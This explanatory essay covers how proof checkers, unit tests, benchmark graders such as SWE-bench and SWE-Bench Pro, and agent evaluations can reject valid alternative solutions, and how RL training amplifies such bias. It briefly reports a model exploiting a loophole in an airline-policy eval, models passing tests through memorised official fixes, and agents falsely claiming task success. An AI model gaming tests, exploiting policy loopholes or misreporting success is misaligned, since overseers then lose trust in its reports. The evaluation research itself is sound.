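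Developers can use Lean's acceptance or rejection of a proof as a training reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives Kimina Prover as an example of training on this result alone, so every proof Lean accepts earns the same reward. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also relies mainly on this reward, but Ren and colleagues added a second one early in training. Their model first plans a proof by listing lemmas, but its finished proofs often had a different structure from the plan, so the team penalised any proof that left out a planned lemma.

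The penalty for omitting planned lemmas can reduce the reward for a valid proof. Suppose the model plans Route A for the counting problem, with one lemma for each of the three counts, and then finds that Lean can evaluate the whole statement directly. Lean accepts the shorter proof, but the proof is penalised because it lacks the planned lemmas. Training compares the rewards of 32 proofs of the same theorem. If Lean accepts all 32 and half of them omit a planned lemma, those 16 score below the average, so training makes the model less likely to write such proofs.

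The penalty restricts the model less than comparison with a reference would, because the model writes the plan itself. A proof by Route B is not penalized if the plan was Route B. The penalty does discourage changing route halfway or dropping a lemma that turned out to be unnecessary. Ren and colleagues report that it made proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems, where a proof in small pieces is easier to complete. This is a good reason to use it early in training. Measuring its effect on variety would require comparing the routes of accepted proofs from models trained with and without it.

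The examples that prepared the model for this training may also have narrowed the range of proof routes it uses. DeepSeek-V3 broke hard theorems into lemmas, and a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove each one. Ren and colleagues kept a theorem only if the small model had proved all its lemmas but couldn't prove the theorem directly. A valid plan was therefore excluded if it had even one lemma the small model couldn't prove, a weakness that rollout labels share.

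### Misstated theorems

If a theorem is misstated, a proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong claim or reject a correct answer. In Lean, "range 100" means the numbers from 0 to 99, so someone who used it for the counting problem would include 0 and leave out 100. Both are divisible by 2 and 5, so the total is still 60, and Lean would accept a proof about the wrong set of numbers. If the writer tried to include 100 with "range 101", the total would be 61, and no derivation could prove the correct answer.

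Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a model's formal proof of a problem from the IMO shortlist. The formal version of the problem contained a false statement, and the proof used it to derive a contradiction. The proof was valid, so Lean accepted it, but it didn't solve the olympiad problem.

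Maintainers of formal collections keep finding misstated theorems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of formally stated mathematical problems, reports that contributors had fixed 291 of them. Of these errors, 83% were of two kinds that arise in translation, when the informal statement is accurate but the formal one doesn't match it. Others came from the informal sources. For example, repeated attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 led to a more precise version of the original problem. The count includes only errors that people found and fixed, so it doesn't show what share of the statements was wrong or how many errors remain.

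Repeated checking can miss faulty statements. Ren and colleagues started from a version of miniF2F that other researchers had already revised, and changed three more of its 488 statements. The true share of faulty statements could be higher than that 0.6%, which counts only the ones they changed.

A formal statement can also be accurate but easier than the original question. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out that some of the collection's formal statements contain the answer, while the informal problem leaves the solver to find it. For example, a prover might only have to prove that a count is 60 instead of finding the count. The paper therefore provides two corrected versions of the collection, one that gives the answer and one that requires the prover to find it.

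Magenta's statement judge checks for these mismatches before anyone attempts a proof. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft" certificate, because a language model decides whether the theorem matches the problem. Having Lean prove that two independent translations are equivalent isn't always a safe alternative, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. The theorems about 1 to 100 and 0 to 99 are both true, so they could pass this test even though the two sets differ. A useful comparison has to check whether the sets themselves are the same. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* recommends writing a formal proof of every theorem in a collection, since errors are easier to notice while proving a statement than while reading it.

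### Acceptance and understanding

In November 2026, work on a long-open problem in quantum computing showed how a formal certificate and human reading can work together. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture states that if a polynomial of degree d has inputs that are all 0 or 1 and values between 0 and 1, at least one input must substantially influence its value, however many inputs there are. It implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof, and the system then improved the result twice.

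Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gave two reasons for believing the proof before having understood it: it had a Lean certificate, and experts had understood it. These protect against different mistakes. The certificate covers every inference, including any that a tired reader would skip, while people who know the conjecture are more likely to notice if the theorem isn't the intended one.

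The experts also made the proof easier to learn from. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganised it around four main steps and connected each to earlier work. To bring out the ideas, they proved a weaker bound on the influence than the original does, though one still strong enough for the conjecture. A grader that rewarded only the strength of the result would score the original higher, but the exposition would be better for most people who want to learn the argument.

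A formal certificate can show that a proof is valid before experts can follow it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found much of the text unclear and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics. Many of the proof's steps would probably have counted as Bad under PRM800K's 30-second rule.

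Formal proofs can also be too long for a person to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without a break.

Twenty-five Fields Medalists objected in September 2026 to treating such results as the goal. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably brought new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The signatories worry that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could displace this work.

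Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disputes the contrast in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding and even of valid proof have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

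Both positions allow Lean to decide whether a proof is valid. They matter more when a grader has to choose between valid proofs. Route C establishes little beyond the number 60, while Route A extends to any upper limit and shows why the overlap matters. Lean accepts both, which is fair if validity is the standard but ignores a difference that a teacher would care about. A grader that also rewarded insight would need a separate score for it, and assigning that score would require the judgements about familiar and unfamiliar ideas that a proof checker avoids.

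### Specifications for software

The same approach works for programs if someone can state precisely what the program must do. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that pass inputs to the libraries. Each program must exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

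This specification doesn't include the library's algorithm, so two image decoders could both satisfy it even if they process the pixels in different orders, use different data structures and share no code. A correct but unusual decoder is at a disadvantage only if it is harder to verify, for instance because its loops need more complicated proofs.

However, an incorrect decoder could also meet the no-crash requirement, for example by turning every photograph into a blank image and exiting normally. A fuller specification could state which image each valid file represents, and any correct decoder would still satisfy it. The specification's writer has to avoid adding requirements that users don't need, such as a particular order of processing, because these would rule out correct programs. Ordinary tests are weaker specifications because they check only chosen inputs.

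The proof also depends on how closely its formal model matches the real system. Anthropic's guarantees assume a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Working from compiled code at least avoids relying on a hand-written description of the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had an AI model formalise a software toolkit in Lean. This led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, but Tolmach and Klaus, whose company works on formal verification, explain that it didn't establish that the toolkit was correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the specification, the formal model and the assumptions.

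## Tests for programs and agents

Most graders of code run a program on chosen inputs instead of proving anything about it. This looks neutral between methods, because a test sees only the result. The counting problem shows where the neutrality ends. Suppose the task is to write a function, count(n), that returns how many of the integers from 1 to n are divisible by 2 or 5. Five programs attempt it:

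- The reference program follows Route A and calls a helper function, multiples(n, k), that counts the multiples of k up to n.
- A second Route A program does the same sum in one line, with no helper.
- A Route B program counts the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and subtracts them from n.
- A Route C program tests every number in a loop.
- The miscount adds n/2 and n/10, both rounded down. It returns 60 for n = 100 but is wrong whenever n ends in a digit from 5 to 9.

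| Test | Reference | Route A, one line | Route B | Route C | Miscount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| count(100) returns 60 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| count(15) returns 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| multiples(100, 5) returns 20 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| count(−1) gives a particular error message | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first two tests check only what the task asked for, and the second is needed to catch the miscount. The third calls a function that the task never mentioned. It rejects Routes B and C, but it also rejects the one-line version of Route A, so it penalises how the code is organised. The fourth requires behaviour nobody requested. Its rejections are also false, but they affect every route equally.

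Time limits can also make some routes fail while others pass, as they do for proof checkers. Rejecting the slow loop in Route C is fair if the task states the limit.

Tests can't easily score a single step of a program, because half a program usually doesn't run. A developer could label steps using rollouts, with the tests in place of the known answer, but faults in the tests would then affect the labels too. If the hidden tests call multiples(n, k), nearly every completion of a Route B program fails, so the program's correct opening lines get labels near 0 no matter how capable the completer is.

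### Problems with several correct outputs

Even a test that checks only the output can favor one method over another when several outputs are correct, as often happens in programming contests. Suppose a problem asks for any three different integers from 1 to 100, each divisible by 2 or 5, that add up to 100. There are 204 such sets, each of which can be printed in six orders, so 1,224 outputs are correct. A program that searches upward from the smallest numbers prints 2, 4, 94. A program that tries multiples of ten first prints 10, 20, 70. A grader that compares the output with a stored 2, 4, 94 rejects the second program only because it searched in a different order.

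Contest organisers deal with this by writing a custom checker, a small program that reads the output and tests the properties the problem requires. Here it would confirm that there are three different integers, that each is in the range and divisible by 2 or 5, and that they add up to 100. Leaving out a property produces the opposite error. For example, a checker that didn't compare the numbers with one another would accept 25, 25, 50. If the problem is to find a shortest path through a network, the checker has to confirm that the printed path exists and compare its length with the known minimum. It shouldn't compare the path itself with the organisers' path.

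A dataset that copies a contest's inputs and expected outputs but not its checker can reject correct programs whose output differs from the stored one. This is easy to miss because programs that happen to print the stored output still pass. Generating new tests with a language model doesn't remove the risk, since Chen and colleagues found that models can add requirements that aren't in the problem.

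### Tests taken from one project's fix

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023, grades models on real software. A model gets a bug report or feature request from an open-source project, along with the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs hidden tests. Some of these fail on the old code and come from the pull request, the set of changes that the project's developers used to resolve the issue. Others check that existing features still work.

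The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, so the tests can depend on details found only in that fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. According to the bug report, the library ignored a certain option. A patch that made the option work would fail the hidden test, which required a warning that the option was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

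OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because OpenAI wanted a clean subset and so took the most severe of the three opinions on each task. That subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks and became the usual measure of coding ability in model announcements.

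Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a further team rechecked every reported fault. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

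| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check features the description doesn't request | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task was to make a diagram tool read type hints. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name, just as the third test in the table above calls multiples. The task description doesn't mention that name, so many valid patches fail before the tests run any of their code. A wide test comes from SymPy, an algebra library. The developers' pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

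OpenAI's summary describes the whole 59.4% as tasks whose tests reject working submissions, but the detailed account also includes faulty descriptions and a miscellaneous group. Only the narrow tests clearly reject alternative solutions because of how they were written, so 35.5% of the audited tasks is the safer figure for that problem.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the full set either. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and some such failures happen because a test rejects good work, so faulty tasks were bound to be overrepresented. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the set's error rate.

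The 362 unaudited tasks may matter most for unusual solutions. If o3 passed a task consistently, the tests must accept some patches, but they could still reject any patch that differs from the kind o3 writes. For example, a test may import a helper function by the name nearly every programmer would choose. An audit that starts from failures would miss such tasks, because only a solver who organises the code differently loses credit.

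Narrow tests also favor models that have seen the official fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, a patch passes the tests only if it includes a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it. A model that hadn't learned about the parameter from the release notes could write an equally good patch and fail.

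Some evidence suggests that automated graders seldom reject acceptable patches. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluator METR had project maintainers review 31 patches covering 27 issues from SWE-bench Verified, to see whether the automated grader had rejected patches they would accept. They found this on one issue, or 3.7%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 19%, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than whether a patch works. They may turn down a working patch because it is untidy or doesn't suit the project, and the grader's rejection of that patch then doesn't count as an error. METR more often found the opposite disagreement, in which patches passed the tests but maintainers would not have merged them.

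### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from the data company Scale AI. Its makers knew about narrow tests. Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research, told Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, that the weaknesses OpenAI had found in the older set were "core motivations" for building the new one. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts rewrote each task as a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes with the names and inputs of the functions the tests call. They were supposed to give enough context without prescribing an implementation.

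In July 2026, OpenAI also published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, agents built on its Codex model ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the official fix before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

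The four kinds of fault have different effects on working solutions:

| Fault | What happens to a working solution | Does the way it was written matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Fails if it lacks details of the official fix | Yes |
| Underspecified description | Fails unless its author guesses a missing requirement | Usually not |
| Misleading description | Fails because it follows the description | Usually not |
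| Low-coverage tests | Passes, but so do incomplete solutions | No |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project with a misleading description. The instructions specify a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so any solution that follows the instructions fails, whatever method it uses.

Low-coverage tests produce false acceptances. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the 731 tasks, while the agents applied it to 4.1%. If each task counts under one main fault, subtracting these leaves 23–25% of the tasks with a fault that can reject good work. A smaller share is specifically unfair to alternative solutions. The two reviews' categories overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had labeled.

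Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, and so failed fewer than 20%. Since 23% of the tasks have faults that can reject good work, at least a few of those tasks must accept some patches. The passing patches may have resembled the official fix because that was the obvious way to write it, or because the model remembered it. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI attached a warning about memorization to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it announced the model.

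Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each task, and argues that every leaderboard should come with these labels. If researchers knew which tasks had overly strict tests, they could collect the patches those tests rejected, check which ones work and count how many differ from the official fix. OpenAI did release the equivalent labels from its 2024 screening.

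The change log for *SWE-Bench Pro* records that Scale AI removed some tests on 9 February, months before the audit. Some were outdated, such as those that required the year to be 2025, and others Scale AI had never meant to include.

### Counting rejected patches

OpenAI counted faulty tasks, and a faulty task may reject one valid patch in a hundred or all of them, so OpenAI's figures aren't false-rejection rates. Datacurve measured something closer to that rate when it introduced DeepSWE, its own set of programming tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the model's judgments with the test results.

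| Tests | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Datacurve rounds the SWE-Bench Pro figures to 25% and 8%. It was comparing a competitor's product with its own, and the judge could be wrong about some patches. Still, the same judge almost always agreed with DeepSWE's tests, so a judge that was too generous in general wouldn't explain the 24%. The judge may have been less reliable on SWE-Bench Pro, where unclear descriptions make correctness harder to judge.

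The 900 attempts per set also cover only 30 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. A single test that rejects every correct patch could therefore add three percentage points or more to the rate. Datacurve's result is still good evidence that SWE-Bench Pro's tests often reject working patches, but the exact figure could change a lot with another 30 tasks.

DeepSWE's low rates come from tests that people wrote by hand to accept any implementation with the requested functionality. Accepting such a wide range of implementations may also let incomplete ones pass. *Veritas* (2026) took the official solution to each of 106 DeepSWE tasks and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 tasks, at least one of the shortened patches still got full marks. This is compatible with Datacurve's 0.3%, because *Veritas* searched for gaps in the tests, while Datacurve tested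 patches that models wrote, and tests can have gaps that affect few such patches.

*Veritas* treats every shortened patch as incomplete by definition, which is the same assumption that makes reference solutions unfair. A block of the official fix could be cleanup that the task doesn't need, in which case a patch without it is a valid alternative that deserves full marks. The same problem arose when *Veritas* removed single lines. Shortened patches passed on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so the paper relies on the figure for blocks. Finding out how many of the 36 blocks mattered would require checking each one.

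### Tests that allow for other solutions

The simplest remedy is to test a program only through its public interface. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), models extend their own code over a series of tasks, and the tests use only the program's command line, network protocol, file formats or other public interfaces. A solution can then have any internal structure. The names in the interface still have to match the ones the tests use, but the instructions or the materials they cite specify those names.

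*Multi-step SWE* gets its expected results by recording what an existing program does, so its tests could reject other valid behavior. If the existing program lists its results alphabetically, the recording makes that order look like a requirement. The researchers guard against this with a final review that requires every tested behavior to appear in the instructions or follow from the cited material. A reviewer could still miss that a different order would be acceptable.

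SWE-Bench Pro deliberately gives the solver more information. If the description names get_annotation, the tests can fairly require that function. Each requirement stated this way saves some valid patches from rejection, but a long list also rules out designs that would have worked. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives one of SWE-Bench Pro's instructions as an example of over-specification. The instruction runs to about 6,000 characters and contains about 39 names and other symbols from the code.

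Snorkel AI's own tasks have short instructions like those a colleague might send. A language-model agent then writes tests to fit each submitted solution, following a procedure that an expert designed for the task. If the solver gave the helper function a different name, the agent can use that name in its tests. This is the most direct solution to the problem in the Pylint example. But an agent that adapts its tests to a solution may also adapt them to the solution's mistakes, for instance by treating an odd result as an intended design choice. Measuring separately how often the agent rejects working patches and how often it accepts faulty ones would show whether this happens.

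Snorkel AI also lets its tests enforce important project conventions that the instructions leave out, because it expects a senior engineer to notice them. OpenAI's approach is partly similar, since its Codex agents looked at nearby code to decide whether a solver could reasonably have inferred a missing detail. So an unstated requirement isn't always a fault. A careful engineer can see that a project formats every date the same way, but can't work out what name a test expects for a function that doesn't exist yet.

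Adding tests has the opposite purpose and should reduce false acceptances, as count(15) does in the counting example. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that the tests in SWE-bench are often too weak to catch patches that leave the issue unresolved, and they had a language model write more. But whoever writes an added test can mistake an incidental detail of the official fix for a requirement, so the rates of false acceptance and false rejection both need checking after each addition.

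Developers commonly check tests by running the official solution through them. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had agents rebuild old software, used this check to find thresholds that no program could reach. The check can't find a test that accepts only the official solution, because that solution passes. To find other faults, the researchers compared programs that models had written separately. When several agreed with one another but not with the expected result, the researchers investigated the test.

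They found 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 were false rejections and 2 were false acceptances. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. The count is lopsided partly because people are more likely to investigate an unexpected failure than an unexpected success. Checking whether programs agree also protects only those in the majority. If the stored answer to the counting problem were 61, this check would expose the error, because Routes A, B and C all return 60. But it wouldn't help the one program that prints 10, 20, 70 when the others print 2, 4, 94.

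### Grading what an agent produced

An agent is a model that acts over many turns, for example by searching files, running commands or sending messages, so it leaves a long record of its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, advises against grading an agent by comparing this record with an expected sequence. It reports that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. The guide's general rule is to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

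For an agent, the product is the state of the world when it finishes. An agent that books flights may say it has booked one, but the grader should look for the reservation in the airline's database. This check catches false claims of success and allows different ways of making the booking.

Checking the outcome doesn't help if the task's designers expect the wrong one. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and, according to Anthropic, came up with a better solution for the user than the expected one. The grader marked it as a failure. Whether this was a false rejection depends on whether the agent only had to follow the policy's wording, which allowed the solution, or also had to respect its purpose, as an airline might argue. The designers would have to specify this before a grader could judge the solution.

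Anthropic gives several examples of graders that rejected good work over details:

- In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests looked for it in one particular place.
- In METR's tests of how long a task models can complete, some instructions asked for a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that stopped at the stated score failed.
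- In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991….

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. It scored 95% after an Anthropic researcher corrected the grading and the model ran with a less restrictive set of tools. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point gain came from each change, but some of it came from the tools, so the gain overstates how many correct results the old grader rejected. Besides rounding, the faults included ambiguous instructions and randomly varying results that no one could reproduce exactly.

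The three examples in the list concern where the agent put a file, when it stopped and how it rounded a number. None shows a penalty simply for using a different method. But the method can affect such details. For example, one solution to a counting problem may end in a formula and another in a number.

When the product is a written answer, a language model often has to judge it, which brings back the difficulties of reference comparison. *Veritas* examined the judge for MCP-Atlas, a set of 500 agent tasks where the judge checks each answer for a list of factual claims. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47 tasks (9.4%). Paraphrasing doesn't explain all of these rejections, because on 25 tasks the judge did not credit all the claims even when the answer repeated the reference word for word. On 72 tasks, it gave different verdicts on the same answer when run twice.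 Taking the majority verdict over several runs would reduce only the random part of the error.

Anthropic's main advice for finding such faults is to read the records of failed attempts. It also suggests that when a strong model tries a task many times and never passes, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. This helps identify tests that reject every attempt, but not graders that accept the usual solution and reject a rare one. Finding those graders requires reading the isolated failures on tasks that models usually pass.

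### Steps that the task requires

Sometimes a task requires specific steps, as with those prescribed in medical guidelines. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles a refund. The grader checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, but it also requires the agent to call three tools: verify_identity, process_refund (for no more than $100) and send_confirmation. Without the identity check, the grader could pass an agent that paid a stranger, because the ticket would still be resolved and the refund processed.

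Anthropic's example for a coding agent also requires specific tool calls, which are harder to justify here. The agent has to fix a flaw that lets users log in with an empty password, and the grader checks for calls to read_file, edit_file and run_tests. An agent could fix the flaw through a general command line and pass every security test without calling edit_file. Anthropic says the example is meant to show the full range of graders, and that in practice teams usually rely on tests plus a model's assessment of code quality.

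The two examples differ in whether the result would still be acceptable if the agent had skipped the step. A login page is just as secure if the agent used a different editor. But a refund without an identity check is a failure even if the customer turns out to be genuine, because the company would have given an impostor the same refund.

Partial credit can also favor one valid route over another. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't complete the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Giving points only for required parts is fair to every route, but points for optional steps, such as looking up the order before asking about the fault, would favor one way of working. The refund example also limits the conversation to ten turns, which could fail an agent that solves the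 problem carefully but slowly. Like a time limit for programs, this is reasonable if long conversations really are a problem and the agent knows the limit.

A grader can test even a justified requirement badly. The identity check has to come before the payment, so a grader that only checks that both calls were made would pass an agent that paid first and verified afterwards. And if the company also accepts customers who have signed in with a security code, a grader that requires the verify_identity call would wrongly fail an agent that relied on that sign-in. A better test would check whether the company's records show that the customer's identity was already confirmed when the refund went out.

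## What training does to the variety of solutions

A test that wrongly rejects a working program lowers one score on a benchmark. If the test supplies the reward in training, the rejection also changes what the model writes next. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of solutions, so a small difference in how the grader scores two approaches can build up over many updates.

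### How a small grading gap grows

Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They try to maximize:

average reward − b × divergence from the starting model

Here b is the strength of the penalty. The divergence, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 if the two models give every solution the same probability, and it grows as they differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result in a few lines. At the optimum, the log of a solution's new probability equals the log of its starting probability plus r/b, where r is its reward, plus a constant. If all solutions by a route have the same expected reward, it follows that:

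final share of a route ∝ starting share × exp(r / b)

The exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

Suppose 70% of a model's solutions to the counting problem follow Route A and 30% follow Route B, and all of them are valid. The grader accepts 95% of the Route A solutions and 60% of the Route B solutions, and b is 0.1. The final ratio of Route A to Route B solutions is then (0.70 / 0.30) × exp((0.95 − 0.60) / 0.1), or about 77 to 1, so Route A ends with 98.7% of the solutions.

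If the grader accepted both routes equally often, the exponentials would cancel and the shares would stay at 70% and 30%. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for any number of equally rewarded options if training converges. So the grader causes all of the narrowing in this calculation. The table shows Route A's final share for other penalties and for a smaller gap between the acceptance rates.

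| Penalty strength b | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 35 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

With a weak penalty, even a 5-point gap nearly eliminates Route B, and step labels estimated from rollouts can easily produce a larger gap. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally that the best strategy gets almost all the probability once its lead in reward is large enough relative to b.

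The calculation also assumes that the grader rejects Route B solutions at random, so rewriting them doesn't help. Suppose instead that the grader always accepts 60% of the model's ways of writing Route B and always rejects the other 40%. Training can shift the model toward the accepted versions, and Route A ends with only about 79% of solutions. A grader that penalises the idea behind a route therefore does much more damage than one that penalises some ways of presenting it.

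### Narrowing with an unbiased check

In practice, training can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds when the grader checks only the final answer and treats every route alike. The first evidence came from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds.

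An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem rises from 5% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from 99.4% to 50% with 100 attempts.

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, so it is only indirect evidence about which routes the model uses. A model could lose Route B entirely and still solve the counting problem every time. Pass@k also counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which is the main objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). The paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It found that training improved this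 measure at every k.

The objection is reasonable, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by accident. But the stricter measure needs a grader for the reasoning. If that grader wrongly rejects unusual arguments and the starting model writes more of them than the trained model, the measure will underrate the starting model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or mainly brings out solutions that the starting model could already find, while reducing their diversity.

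Counting strategies directly is harder, because someone has to decide when two solutions differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that judgement with ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program checks each solution and identifies which one it is. In the Countdown tasks, a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and the program puts each calculation into a standard form before comparing it with others. The program also compares routes to the same answer in the algebra tasks. In the graph-coloring and ingredient-selection tasks, however, different solutions are different valid answers. The model writes Python code in a fifth group of tasks.

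Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct solutions to a problem differ:

variety = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of the different solutions)

Variety is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42 when the shares are 70% and 30%, and about 0.03 when they are 98.7% and 1.3%. Unlike pass@k, this measure doesn't rise just because a model becomes more accurate.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement learning methods on each of the five kinds of task. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way, and after training with one of the methods, Dr.GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. The program gave every correct solution the same reward, so a bias against particular solutions can't explain the loss.

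Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-coloring problems. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but they produced an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. Across the first three difficulty levels, the seven commercial and open frontier models tested got 99.1% of answers right, with an average variety score of 0.23. Among models with under 2 billion parameters, the most varied had a variety score of 0.57 but solved only 27.3% of its problems. These figures describe finished models, so they don't show how much of the repetition came from reinforcement learning.

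### Why equal rewards don't keep the shares equal

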